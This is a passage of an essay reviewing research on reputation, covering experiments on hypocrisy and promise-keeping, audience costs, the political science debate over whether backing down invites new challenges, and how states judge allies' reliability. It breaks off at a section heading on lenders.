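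The extra weight people give to bad acts also seems to depend on how bad the acts are. *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* (Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund, 2017) tested for this asymmetry using everyday behaviour. In the study, 72 students saw ten acts by each of eight strangers, one act at a time, and kept updating a rating of each stranger's warmth from 0 to 100. (Psychologists count trustworthiness and morality as part of warmth.) A cold act might be arriving late at a meeting and falsely blaming the bus. Ratings of the mainly cold strangers fell by 22 points on average and ratings of the mainly warm ones rose by 19, too small a difference to rule out chance.

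When the students predicted what the strangers would do next, they drew stronger conclusions from good behaviour than from bad. They gave the warm strangers a 67% chance of warm acts and a 32% chance of cold ones. They gave the cold strangers a 46% chance of warm acts and a 56% chance of cold ones, a much smaller gap. A second experiment, with 96 students, found no sign that competent acts counted for more than incompetent ones.

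*You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* reports four studies in which Italian and American participants thought a moral person was more likely to do something moderately immoral than an immoral person was to do something moderately moral. If everybody tells small lies now and then, a small lie reveals little about the person who tells it. Skowronski and Carlston's rule for honesty therefore probably holds best for acts that decent people almost never commit. People may forgive a firm far more readily for publishing a promised report a month late than for falsifying it.

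### Hypocrisy and promises

Actors often make moral claims before they act, and observers then judge their actions against those claims. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. Condemning cheating suggests that the speaker doesn't cheat, so a cheater who condemns it gets undeserved credit for honesty.

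The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes one of five studies on hypocrisy, in which 619 people read four scenarios online. Participants thought better of people who condemned a wrong, and they found condemnation more convincing than a plain claim to behave well. If the speaker turned out to be guilty of the same wrong, participants judged that person more harshly than someone who had directly lied about their own conduct.

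The researchers then tested whether people object to the false signal or to the inconsistency, using characters who condemned a wrong but admitted committing it themselves. Their words and deeds still conflicted, but participants did not judge them negatively. ZME Science (2017) quotes Jordan as saying that people saw these honest hypocrites as no worse than those who did the same thing and kept quiet. Admitting to an unrelated wrong did not help, so the admission has to correct the impression the condemnation gave.

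This suggests that an actor that publicly criticises its rivals for breaking commitments gains more trust than one that only describes its own good conduct, but has more to lose if it then breaks its own. It also suggests that people may be lenient towards an actor that admits in advance how far it falls short.

Other experiments make such candour look less attractive. Huppert and colleagues, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology about work they published in 2023, report that people punish moral nuance even more than hypocrisy. Participants judged a liar who had said that lying is sometimes acceptable more harshly than one who had said that it never is. They took the absolute statement as a sign of future honesty even after seeing the speaker break it. Speakers therefore have a reason to make unqualified promises that they may not keep. These findings are compatible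 with the earlier ones if people forgive someone who admits to a fault but distrust someone who defends it as a principle.

A promise adds an obligation to a particular person. In an experiment by Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley that Chicago Booth describes, 60 students could earn money for each puzzle they solved, up to 40, but did not have time to finish alone. Each got a partner who promised to solve ten. The researchers had secretly told the partners to solve five, ten or fifteen. Students were happier with partners who solved the promised ten than with those who solved five. But they were no happier with partners who solved fifteen than with those who solved ten, and thought they had worked no harder.

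*Why businesses should work to keep their promises*, in Chicago Booth Review, reports that people rated their happiness, on a scale from −5 to 5, at about −3 after a broken promise, 4 after a kept one and 3 after one that the other person had exceeded. Gneezy told Time that people see promise-breakers as more selfish and less fair. She also found that people do appreciate it when someone exceeds an expectation that does not come from a promise.

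Someone judging only reliability has good reason to treat partners who solved ten and those who solved fifteen alike, because both kept their word. But an actor that does more than it promised, hoping this will protect it when it later breaks a promise, may earn very little goodwill.

### What people consult when they judge resolve

These experiments mostly concern individuals, but *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) examined how people judge countries. About 2,000 American adults read descriptions of two countries in a dispute and said which was more likely to stand firm. The researchers used a conjoint design, varying many attributes at random and all at once to separate the effect of each. The attributes were each country's military strength, its stake in the dispute, its form of government, the signals it had sent, its conduct in earlier disputes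 and facts about its leader.

Participants relied heavily on capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions, so Kertzer and colleagues call them "intuitive deterrence theorists". Past actions influenced them even though they also had information about each country's strength and interests. This is evidence against the idea that the public considers past actions only when it lacks better information.

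Participants also rated democracies as less resolute than autocracies. Many political scientists had argued that a democratic leader's threats are more believable because voters can punish a leader who backs down. If participants had reasoned this way, they should have rated democracies as more resolute.

Kertzer and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with members of Israel's parliament, who have more experience of such decisions. The politicians agreed with the American public about costly signals and democracies. This makes it harder to dismiss the results as naive, but the reported agreement does not extend to past actions. The experiment also gave participants each country's record in a sentence, whereas an official in a real crisis has to remember an old episode, judge it relevant and decide what happened in it.

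Officials also have opinions about the country they are judging. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China held large military exercises around the island, and its forces crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait. Many foreign observers took this as proof that China was willing to use force. Others concluded that China had made threats and then backed away from real military action.

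Past conduct may matter even when observers don't infer anything about character from it. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* reports a survey experiment on quasi-elites, people closer to policymakers than an ordinary sample, and finds evidence that beliefs about other people's beliefs contribute to reputations for resolve. Suppose a government stands firm in one crisis. In the next, it may press harder because it expects its rival to be afraid. A rival that foresees this has a reason to give way, even if it privately thinks the government stood firm earlier only because of luck. So standing firm might still help in a later crisis even if Mercer is right about how observers explain conduct.

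Danielle Lupton studied how people form these judgements about a new leader. Participants in her online experiment followed a fictional foreign leader through a summit, negotiations and a crisis. At each stage they could look up what the leader had said or done, or facts about the country. Firm statements affected their judgements most at the summit, when they knew little else about the leader, although the difference from later stages was small. First impressions also influenced later judgements.

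Participants also judged the leader's later behaviour against the earlier statements, and raised or lowered their opinion accordingly. A leader who opens with firm words therefore makes a good first impression that partly lasts, but their reputation can fall further if they give way. Lupton's later book combines survey experiments with studies of Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy, and the reviewers in H-Diplo's *Roundtable 14-12* (2023) particularly praised its evidence.

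### Penalties from an actor's own public

Audience costs depend on how a leader's own public judges a broken commitment. Michael Tomz measured them in a survey experiment published in 2007. He told American adults about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president stayed out from the start. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. About a third of people disapproved of the president who stayed out, and about half disapproved of the one who made the empty threat. The United States did not fight in either version, so the difference reflects the broken threat. The penalty was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down, and many people who disapproved said they worried about the country's reputation.

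Leaders can reduce this penalty by giving a reason. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found that people punished a president much less for backing down if he said that new information had shown intervention to be a mistake. Kelley's principle of discounting predicts this, since the new information gives people a reason for the retreat other than weak character. Leaders can easily make up this excuse, especially when the information is secret. If the public accepts it without evidence, making a public threat does little to commit a leader to carrying it out.

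Erik Lin-Greenberg (2019) found that audience costs were also lower when a leader replaced a threatened measure with a different one. People seem to treat such a threat partly as a promise to deal with the problem, and to accept more than one way of doing so. Lin-Greenberg did not study firms, but a company that replaces a promised safeguard with a weaker one might be judged as leniently.

People may also decide that the leader was wrong to make the commitment but right to abandon it. Someone could think that Obama should never have drawn a red line in Syria and still be glad that he did not bomb. That person would probably think less of Obama's judgement but not conclude that he lacked resolve.

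Citizens also differ in what they want from a leader. In *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs*, Brutger and Kertzer (2018) argue that reputation has several dimensions, which can conflict, and that citizens weigh them according to their outlook on foreign affairs. A hawkish voter may fear that a retreat will make the country look weak, while a dovish one may worry more that fighting will make it look aggressive. A leader will not persuade both with the same appeal to the nation's reputation.

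Most of this work concerns threats to fight. Jack Levy and colleagues (2015) also tested the opposite case, in which a president sends troops to a conflict after promising to stay out. People disapproved of this president more than of one who sent troops without having promised anything. They seem to have objected to the inconsistency itself, since fear of looking weak can hardly explain disapproval of a president who used force. This suggests that the public can also punish an actor for breaking a promise of restraint.

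## Whether backing down in one crisis invites the next

Many Americans who disapprove of a president for backing down say they worry about their country's reputation. Political scientists have searched diplomatic records to find out whether foreign leaders judge governments by their past retreats, and several of the best-known studies concluded that they don't. According to *Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan?* (Myrick and Wang 2026), a government's conduct in one crisis can deter a different opponent in another only if that opponent revises its opinion of the government, applies that opinion to the new dispute, and changes its plans as a result.

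### What the critics found in the archives

In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), Hopf asked what Soviet leaders had learned from conflicts in the Third World. The Soviet side had gained in some, including Vietnam, Angola and Nicaragua, and lost in others, such as Grenada in 1983. He called Vietnam a crucial case for deterrence theory. If a superpower's defeat in a long war did not make its main rival expect weakness elsewhere, smaller retreats were unlikely to. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's summary, Hopf found that Soviet leaders inferred nothing from American conduct in the Third World about what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia.

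*The Credibility Trap* goes further. It draws on Soviet archives that partly opened after the Cold War, and on interviews with former officials, to argue that Soviet leaders never questioned American resolve and that both they and Chinese leaders thought the Americans reckless rather than timid. If so, the United States fought in Vietnam to correct a belief that its main adversaries did not hold. Other scholars read the evidence differently, including John Orme, who argued in 1992 that Soviet leaders did, in several cases, infer a lack of resolve from weak American responses in earlier conflicts.

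Jonathan Mercer took his evidence from three crises before the First World War, over Morocco in 1905–06, Bosnia in 1908–09 and Morocco again in 1911. In the Bosnian crisis, Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, and Serbia protested and looked to Russia for support. Russia gave way in March 1909 when Germany demanded that it accept the annexation. Deterrence theory, as Mercer stated it, implies that Russia's adversaries should then have expected it to give way the next time. Mercer argued that adversaries attribute a retreat to the circumstances, so they don't conclude that the state will retreat again. Russia's circumstances in 1909 were bad because it had lost a war to Japan and gone through a revolution only a few years before, and it did not give way in July 1914, after it had rearmed.

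But people can also base a forecast on circumstances. A German official who thought Russia had yielded because its army was not ready had reason to expect it to yield again until the army was ready. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, citing Gregory Miller, say that Mercer's case studies cannot rule out this kind of reasoning.

Daryl Press made the most direct case against reputation in *The Credibility of Power* (2004). He argued that leaders judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to, rather than by whether it has backed down before. He applied this to the 1930s, when Britain and France repeatedly gave way to Hitler. He found that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it shifted towards Germany.

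The 1930s are a hard test case because the Allies kept retreating while their military position worsened. Either could explain why Hitler stopped believing them, so Press has to rely on the reasons German leaders gave at the time. According to one record of a meeting in August 1939, Hitler told his generals that their enemies were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich. This well-known remark counts against Press's argument.

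The Cold War is a better test, because Press's theory and the reputation theory make opposite predictions about it. In *What causes credibility?*, his 2001 doctoral thesis, Press used American and British archives to trace how officials judged Soviet threats over Berlin and Cuba from 1958 to 1962. The Soviets repeatedly made threats in those years and then backed down. In November 1958, for example, Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. If broken threats destroy credibility, Soviet credibility should have collapsed, but Press found that it grew. The officials worried constantly about their own countries' reputations, but they did not use the Soviet Union's record to predict what it would do.

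Khrushchev's retreats may still have hurt his credibility somewhat, since his threats might have become even more believable if he had carried some out. But other changes, such as growing Soviet power, outweighed any loss.

Press also limits his claim. *Daryl Press in "The Atlantic"* (Marquez, 2014) quotes him as saying that power and interests, not past behaviour, drive a country's credibility "at least during crises". That might be true even if past behaviour affects whether a crisis happens.

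*Fighting for Credibility* (Harvey and Mitton 2016) argues that Hopf, Mercer and Press refuted a theory that no serious scholar holds. Harvey and Mitton know of no prominent deterrence theorist who thought that past behaviour alone determines credibility, or that fighting for credibility makes sense whatever the balance of power and interests. This is a fair defence of the theorists, but American officials came closer to the simple theory when they justified staying in Vietnam mainly by reputation. The evidence from Hopf, Mercer and Press counts heavily against that decision.

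### How the past can work through beliefs about interests

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accept that leaders in a crisis talk mostly about power and interests. But they argue in *Revisiting Reputation* that leaders judge another state's interests partly from its past conduct, and may no longer mention the episode that shaped their view. A historian reading the minutes would then count the leaders' remarks as support for Press.

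Press wrote that reputation would matter if leaders used an adversary's record to judge its interests or its power, but he mostly looked for leaders who justified a forecast by citing an earlier crisis. He therefore paid least attention to beliefs about interests, which Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note are the main way reputation works in formal models.

If past conduct can influence decisions without anyone mentioning it, its absence from archival records is not evidence that reputation doesn't matter. Those who argue that reputation matters then need to say what would count as evidence against their view. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo suggest looking at whether crises begin, because leaders have the least other information about an opponent before a crisis starts. Once it has started, leaders can watch the other side negotiate and mobilise, and their estimate of it already includes their older impressions.

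Reputation can also change what a challenger asks for. A government that looks weak attracts larger demands, and it may resist those as often as a firmer government resists smaller ones. A study that counted only which side won each crisis might therefore show no difference between the two governments.

Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falklands fits this account, because its foreign minister had inferred from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight. Argentina had sought the islands for decades, and Britain had refused to make the islanders accept a transfer. Argentine leaders were reluctant to commit to an invasion, so Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think they might never have attacked if Britain had stood firm in earlier cases. During the crisis, Argentine representatives talked about how little Britain valued the islands rather than about those cases.

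Most scholars agree that the junta also wanted a foreign success to distract Argentines from trouble at home, and leaders in that position may believe whatever makes an attack look safe. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that the junta would probably not have invaded if it had not underestimated Britain. The junta had also mistakenly grouped the Falklands with Britain's colonies, but the British did not think of the islands as a colony. A reputation can therefore help cause a war even when it is a poor guide to what the other side will do.

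### What happened after states yielded

To test whether the Falklands case is typical, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a data set of 2,332 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats and border violations to wars. They arranged it by year and by directed pair of states, so an Argentine challenge to Britain counts separately from a British challenge to Argentina. They separated the two because governments that back down sometimes pick a fight afterwards to restore their image. In May 1975, weeks after the fall of Saigon, President Gerald Ford's administration reacted aggressively to Cambodia's seizure of the American container ship Mayaguez to show resolve. If they had counted every dispute a country was in, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo would have mistaken some of its own aggression for challenges from others.

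They counted a retreat as damaging only if the country yielded without using force, and a success as helpful only if the country used force and achieved all its aims. Observers could interpret most other outcomes either way. Egypt lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973, for example, but gained politically, partly because fighting despite its military weakness had shown resolve.

A retreat scores 1 in the following year and loses 0.1 each year after that. A country that yielded in 1990 would score 1 in 1991, 0.5 in 1996 and 0 in 2001. The researchers assumed this ten-year decay, though they also tried other rates.

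They then estimated how this score related to the chance of a new challenge, allowing for each pair's national capabilities, distance, alliances, forms of government and great-power status. They also allowed for how many disputes the target had been in over the previous decade. A country with many disputes has more chances to yield and tends to face more challenges, so yielding and being challenged would be correlated even if nobody learned from its retreats.

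| Situation | Estimated risk of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, ignoring how many disputes the country had | More than 2.5 times that of a country that had not yielded for ten years |
| Yielded last year, allowing for its number of disputes | More than twice as high |
| Yielded last year, counting only challengers other than the one it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year | More than 15 times as high for a new territorial dispute |
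| Yielded over something else last year | Somewhat higher for a new territorial dispute, but not statistically significant |
| No victory by force in ten years | 50% higher than for a country that won last year |
| Leader who yielded has since left office | No detectable difference from a leader who stayed |

A doubled risk can still be small, since most pairs of countries have no dispute in most years. A neighbour with a 1% chance of starting one in a given year would now have a 2% chance. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo find that the effect is slightly larger than that of replacing one full democracy in a pair with a full autocracy, but smaller than the effects of many measures of power.

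The link between yielding and new challenges held with retreats taken from a separate data set on international crises, and in comparisons of each pair of states only with itself at other times. It also held when countries were scored on their whole recent record. The score is a country's retreats minus its victories, divided by all its disputes, with more weight given to recent ones. A country that yielded in one of two equally recent disputes and drew the other would score 0.5.

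The evidence that victory deters challengers is weaker. It disappears if the researchers don't control for the number of past disputes. They have a good reason to control for it, because states that fight often have more victories but also more challengers, which could hide a real benefit from winning. Mercer's theory fits the finding that victory deters challengers but not the finding that yielding invites them, since he argues that adversaries rarely earn a reputation for weakness.

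The 60% increase among onlookers matters most for Schelling's argument, which depends on governments learning from disputes they took no part in. Onlookers seem to learn something, but less than the government that won the concession. That government may also come back because it wanted more than it got the first time.

The territorial results also suggest that a reputation carries over only partly from one kind of dispute to another. The estimated effect of retreats over other matters just missed the usual standard for significance (*p* = 0.067), so some effect is still possible. But it was far smaller than the effect of yielding over territory, and the difference was statistically significant. A similar pattern appeared in disputes over who should govern a country, but not in disputes over policy, perhaps because policy disputes are so varied.

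The fifteenfold figure may overstate the effect of backing down, because countries often dispute the same border for decades. A state with such a border is likely both to yield at some point and to face another claim later. The statistical controls don't directly measure how many unsettled claims each country faces.

### Whether the study measures reputation

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, a political scientist who studies American coercion, rejects this interpretation in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016). Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo define a reputation for resolve as others' perception of a state's willingness to risk war, but their data record how disputes ended, not what anyone perceived. In her view, they have shown only that a state that is good at winning disputes is less likely to fight later. She also doubts that all governments would draw the same lesson from a dispute,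 which could be anything from a war to an argument over fishing rights, and apply it consistently years later.

She is right about the measure. Nobody has a record of what officials in every country believed over two centuries, so Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo infer those beliefs from the pattern of challenges. But lasting weakness could produce much the same pattern. A government with a demoralised army may yield this year and attract another challenge next year because the army is still demoralised, even if everyone has forgotten the retreat. The study's index of capabilities combines demographic, economic and military figures, so it would miss low morale or a divided cabinet. The researchers also compare each pair of states with itself over time, which accounts for permanent weaknesses but not for one that lasts several years, as Russia's did after 1905.

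Her objection that governments draw different lessons from a retreat is weaker. If some see it as weakness and others as prudence, their reactions partly cancel out and the average effect shrinks. But Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's argument requires only that reactions tend in one direction.

The effect of yielding is also hard to measure because challengers tend to pick on governments that already look weak. The governments that yield were probably more attractive targets to begin with, so some of the apparent effect of yielding may come from whatever attracted the first challenge. James Fearon found a related flaw in earlier studies by Paul Huth and his co-authors, which grouped states that had bargained well in a previous crisis with states that had no previous crisis. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo guard against part of this problem by repeating their analysis on countries with at least one dispute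 in the previous decade.

Leaders' choices about when to back down can also make reputation look less important than it is. Leaders who expect a retreat to be disastrous will fight instead, so the data contain mostly retreats by leaders who thought they could bear the consequences. Nobody knows how far this offsets the first bias.

General weakness does not easily explain why the issue a country yielded over matters so much. If challengers were only taking advantage of a weak state, a retreat over trade should predict a territorial challenge about as well as a retreat over land does. Someone who doubts that retreats encourage challengers would have to point to another factor as well, such as unsettled borders. The study therefore makes it likely that retreats do encourage challengers, but the true effect may be well below a doubling.

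### American threats and Saddam Hussein

Pfundstein Chamberlain had started the exchange by examining cases in which the United States threatened another state to make it change its behaviour. She found that in crises between 1945 and 2007, the United States always carried out such threats when the target refused to comply. Its targets should therefore have had no doubt that it would act. Yet after the Cold War its threats failed more often than they succeeded. She concludes that following through on one threat does not make the next one work, so it is foolish to intervene mainly to protect a reputation.

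Saddam Hussein is her main example. Before the 2003 invasion, he believed that the United States would attack and still refused to give in. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that he relied heavily on a different part of the American record, which convinced him that the Americans would not accept the losses needed to overthrow him. He remembered that the United States had left Lebanon soon after losing marines there in 1983, and he drew similar lessons from its decision not to advance on Baghdad in 1991, its exit from Somalia and its reluctance to risk casualties in Kosovo.

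Much of this disagreement disappears if resolve is divided, as Pfundstein Chamberlain proposes, into three kinds: willingness to start military action, willingness to accept losses once it is under way, and willingness to inflict violence on the opponent. In Libya in 2011, the United States was willing to bomb but not to send ground troops. Bombing a weak state puts relatively few of a superpower's own troops at risk, so a long record of doing so is weak evidence of how many casualties it would accept. Saddam therefore had good evidence that the Americans would start a war, but he thought he also had good evidence that they would give up before winning it.

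Saddam, like the Argentine junta, was wrong about the war he faced. His reasoning supports both Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's view that leaders learn from an opponent's past and Pfundstein Chamberlain's view that carrying out every threat can fail to produce the reputation a government wants.

Observers disagreed about whether the United States had backed down in Syria. After the Syrian government killed about 1,400 people with sarin in August 2013, Obama threatened air strikes, and many commentators cited Hopf, Mercer and Press in urging him to drop the threat. Syria then agreed to give up its chemical weapons, and the United States did not strike. Harvey and Mitton count this as a success for a credible threat and credit it partly to earlier American conduct in Iraq. But Obama had also moved warships into the eastern Mediterranean and asked Congress to authorise force, so Press could explain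 the same result by power and interests at the time.

### Beliefs about what the other side believes

States choose their crises, but experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what participants read about a country's past. Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul did this in a survey experiment for *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining*. They estimate that beliefs about other people's beliefs accounted for 40% to 70% of the reputational effect they measured.

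When a government presses harder because it expects its rival to be afraid, the rival can become less willing to resist, which encourages the government further. Dafoe and his co-authors call resolve interdependent for this reason. If past conduct made people 10 percentage points more likely to expect a country to stand firm, their estimate would mean that 4 to 7 of those points came from reasoning about what each side expects of the other, and 3 to 6 from a direct judgement about the country.

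Archival studies could easily miss this, because an official may dismiss a rival's reputation in private but still advise caution, knowing the rival expects others to be afraid. The exact percentages deserve less weight than the mechanism, because they come from people reading about an imaginary crisis and could be very different in a real one.

### When fighting makes a country look less resolved

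Schelling and the chain-store theorists treated fighting mainly as evidence about a government's resolve. In his 2022 dissertation, *Dovish Reputation Theory*, Schwartz argues that fighting can also change that resolve. A costly war can leave a country's public and leaders tired of war and less willing to fight again. Foreign observers notice this weariness and lower their estimate of the country's resolve, even though it did not back down.

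He tested the argument with survey experiments on the general public and members of the British Parliament, statistics on party manifestos and militarized disputes, and studies of the First World War and the first Iraq War. Like Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, he found that backing down hurts a reputation for resolve, all else equal. But fighting also hurt it when signs of war weariness followed, and the damage could equal or exceed what the country had gained by not backing down.

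The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (March 2026), which describes this research as due to appear in the *Journal of Politics*, lists four conditions that each make war weariness more likely: the war aims to change a regime rather than restrain a country's aggression abroad, few direct security interests are at stake, the human and financial costs are high, and the fighting ends in defeat. A war fought mainly for reputation is likely to meet at least one of these conditions, because a government with strong interests at stake would not need reputation as a reason to fight.

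After eighteen American soldiers died in Somalia in October 1993, President Bill Clinton sent more troops and warned that otherwise "it would be open season on Americans". American forces left within months, and Saddam Hussein came to see Somalia as evidence that the United States could not tolerate casualties. Clinton might have damaged America's reputation for resolve less by leaving at once, or by never making the mission a test of credibility, but nobody can know how Saddam would have interpreted either choice.

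The American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026 revived the question. Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser to President Donald Trump, suggested that Trump had been thinking of the criticism he received for promising to support Iranian protesters and then doing nothing. She expected the attack to strengthen deterrence, since nobody would now doubt that the United States would act. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation notes that Schwartz's theory implies the opposite, because early polls showed relatively strong opposition among Americans, but it also says it was too early to judge.

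Treisman (2004) argues that fighting may improve a state's reputation but leaves it with fewer resources to deter the next challenger, so even a highly resolved state will sometimes do better to give way. If observers understand this, they will not take a concession as a sign of low resolve, because resolved and unresolved states would both have made it. He also applies the argument to monopolists, which are modeled in the chain-store game as able to fight any number of price wars without running out of money.

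In Duck of Minerva's *How the Iran War harms U.S. deterrence*, respondents who ranked ways of deterring China consistently put American conventional forces and stronger alliances at the top, and standing firm against other rivals much lower. They ranked standing firm lower still when they learned that it would weaken American forces. The rankings show what respondents think would deter China, which may not match what Chinese leaders think.

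### What the two sides now share

Hardly anyone in this debate still argues that states should fight solely for a reputation for resolve, or that following through on threats never matters. Harvey and Mitton agree with the critics that fighting only to maintain such a reputation is foolish. Schelling thought the reputation the United States gained in Korea was worth about 30,000 American dead. In 2016, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo judged that losing so many lives for reputation would be excessive now that the United States had no adversary like the Soviet Union. Pfundstein Chamberlain, meanwhile, accepts that targets would hardly take American demands seriously if the United States never followed through.

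Debs, Blankenship and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 14-12*, describe the debate over how much a typical retreat matters as unresolved, and note that sceptics can still say circumstances matter most. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think reputation matters most to countries with commitments in many places. A country with one border to defend can station its army there, but the United States can't concentrate its forces in Europe, Asia and the Middle East at the same time, so it depends on most potential challengers deciding not to test it.

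Leaders have differed widely in how much weight they give to reputation. Jimmy Carter resisted repeated advice from his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to fight for it, whereas Bill Clinton often invoked it in crises. Barack Obama said that bombing someone to prove that you are willing to bomb someone is just about the worst reason to use force. If governments know that leaders differ, they should infer less about a new leader from how the previous one behaved. But Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a change of leader did little to lower the risk of a new challenge. Their study measures only reputation for resolve, and they leave open whether reputations for honesty and reliability are as general.

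## Reputations for keeping promises to allies, lenders and rivals

A government can threaten a neighbour without its consent, but a promise usually does little for the government unless someone accepts it. An ally has to sign the treaty, and a lender has to hand over the money. Anyone who distrusts the promise can refuse the deal or ask for more in return. An actor with a bad record can therefore lose future agreements even if nobody sets out to punish it.

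*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* (Blandford 2011) explains that states seldom impose direct sanctions on a government that breaks a treaty, since sanctions also hurt whoever imposes them. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman therefore treats a government's reputation for compliance as a form of collateral, which it loses if it breaks its word. Guzman doubted that this collateral was valuable enough to affect decisions about war and arms. Alliances are a good test of his view, because an ally that keeps its promise may have to go to war.

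### Whether promise-breakers find new allies

Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, studied alliances rather than crises because treaties are public and their terms are fairly clear. Outsiders can compare what a government promised with what it did, whereas threats in a crisis are often vague. He tested whether a leader's record of honouring or violating alliances affected the chance that a pair of states would form a new one while that leader was in office. Leaders who had violated an alliance were less likely to gain new allies. Leaders' records also affected the disputes their countries got into. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, which uses data from 1816 to 2000, similarly finds that states with a record of upholding agreements are more likely to join future alliances.

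Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, doubted that the penalty for violating an alliance is large. They checked which of 60 states with alliances that had ended before 1950 later formed another. Of the 18 states responsible for a violation, 17 (94%) found new allies, compared with 31 (74%) of the 42 states with clean records.

These figures show that a breach doesn't permanently shut a state out of alliances, but they are weak evidence against Gibler. Finding at least one ally in the 55 years after 1949 is an easy test to pass, and by then most of the leaders who broke the earlier treaties had left office. States that make many alliances also have more chances both to break one and to sign another. Gibler's claim is about a particular leader's chance of getting a new alliance, and that chance could fall by half without preventing the country from eventually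 finding an ally.

A government may still want a powerful ally that it doesn't fully trust. Narang and LeVeck, in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, compare such a government to an investor who buys a risky asset but limits the damage by holding others. In their data for 1919 to 2001, states with bad records were more likely to join alliances of three or more members than two-member pacts. States that signed a two-member pact with an unreliable partner tended to sign more two-member pacts with other states.

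If an ally has a 70% chance of turning up, a state that relies on it alone has a 30% chance of being abandoned. With three such allies, each deciding independently, the chance that none turns up is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. But if the same regional crisis would keep all three at home, the state is hardly safer than with one. Narang and LeVeck therefore expect states to prefer a mix of allies that are unlikely to fail together.

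Distrusted partners also get stricter terms. According to Narang and LeVeck, Michaela Mattes found that when a partner has broken earlier treaties, states write more precise ones, tie the alliance to other issues and build more joint military institutions. Gregory Miller, who studied alliances before the First World War, found that unreliable states had fewer allies to choose from and less freedom under the treaties they signed. These losses would not show up in a count of alliances.

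Allies often break their promises. An influential earlier estimate was that states honoured about 75% of their alliance commitments when a war triggered them. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to 2003 and put the figure at 50%. Both figures probably understate how reliable alliances are, because aggressors tend to avoid attacking states whose allies they expect to fight.

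### When loyalty to one ally alarms another

Henry argues in *What Allies Want* (2020) that a government's ideal ally is one whose interests match its own, rather than one that is loyal as such. A government fears that an ally will stay out of a war in which the government needs help (abandonment) or drag it into a war it doesn't want (entrapment). Henry uses "reliable" to describe an ally with matching interests, not one that keeps its promises. On this account, a state can reassure one ally by letting another down.

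Henry tests this on the First Taiwan Strait Crisis. In September 1954 Communist China shelled Quemoy, a small island just off the mainland held by Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government on Taiwan. The United States had never publicly promised to defend Quemoy, but it had encouraged the Nationalists to hold it. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that a Nationalist retreat would have disastrous consequences in Korea, Japan and the Philippines. He also told the British that stopping an all-out assault might require atomic weapons. Henry used American and Australian archives to find out what the other allies wanted.

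| Ally | What it wanted or did |
|---|---|
| Britain | Urged the Nationalists' evacuation of the islands, at first privately and later in Parliament |
| New Zealand | Proposed a ceasefire at the UN Security Council |
| Australia | Suggested that it and others might join in defending Taiwan if the Nationalists left the islands |
| Canada | Warned that the Americans would fight alone if they used nuclear weapons |
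| Japan | Feared war above all; the American ambassador expected relief there if the islands fell |
| Philippines | Wanted the islands defended, and feared that it might be abandoned next |
| South Korea | Wanted a wider war, which might let it restart its own with North Korea |

In January 1955 the Americans offered to guarantee Quemoy publicly if the Nationalists evacuated the Tachen Islands. After the British objected, the Americans went back on the offer and told Chiang that the guarantee would have to stay secret. In April President Dwight Eisenhower decided not to defend Quemoy and sent envoys to persuade Chiang to leave it. Chiang refused, and the crisis ended only when China offered talks. The United States broke its word to one ally partly to calm several others, and Henry finds no sign that those others trusted it less as a result.

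This is strong evidence against Dulles's belief that every ally wanted to see firmness. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened if the United States had abandoned Taiwan itself. The five allies that urged restraint thought the islands were not worth a nuclear war, so giving them up would have told those allies little about whether the Americans would defend what mattered. But an adviser to the Philippine president reported that many Filipinos thought a failure to defend Quemoy would lead to an American withdrawal from Taiwan and then from the Philippines. Schelling would have expected this inference, although American diplomats in Manila thought it rested on an exaggerated idea of the islands' importance. Henry acknowledges that he can't generalise from a single crisis, and his later book, *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, extends the argument to five cases, all involving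 American alliances in Asia and the Pacific.

Henry and Gibler disagree less than they seem to. A government choosing an ally wants to know whether that ally would fight for it. The ally's past abandonment of another state is useful evidence if the two states are in similar positions, as the Philippines believed it and the Nationalists were. It is much weaker evidence if the abandoned state was reckless or wanted help with something the treaty hardly covered. Across many alliances, cases where the states are in similar positions could easily be common enough to produce Gibler's result.

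### How lenders judge a default

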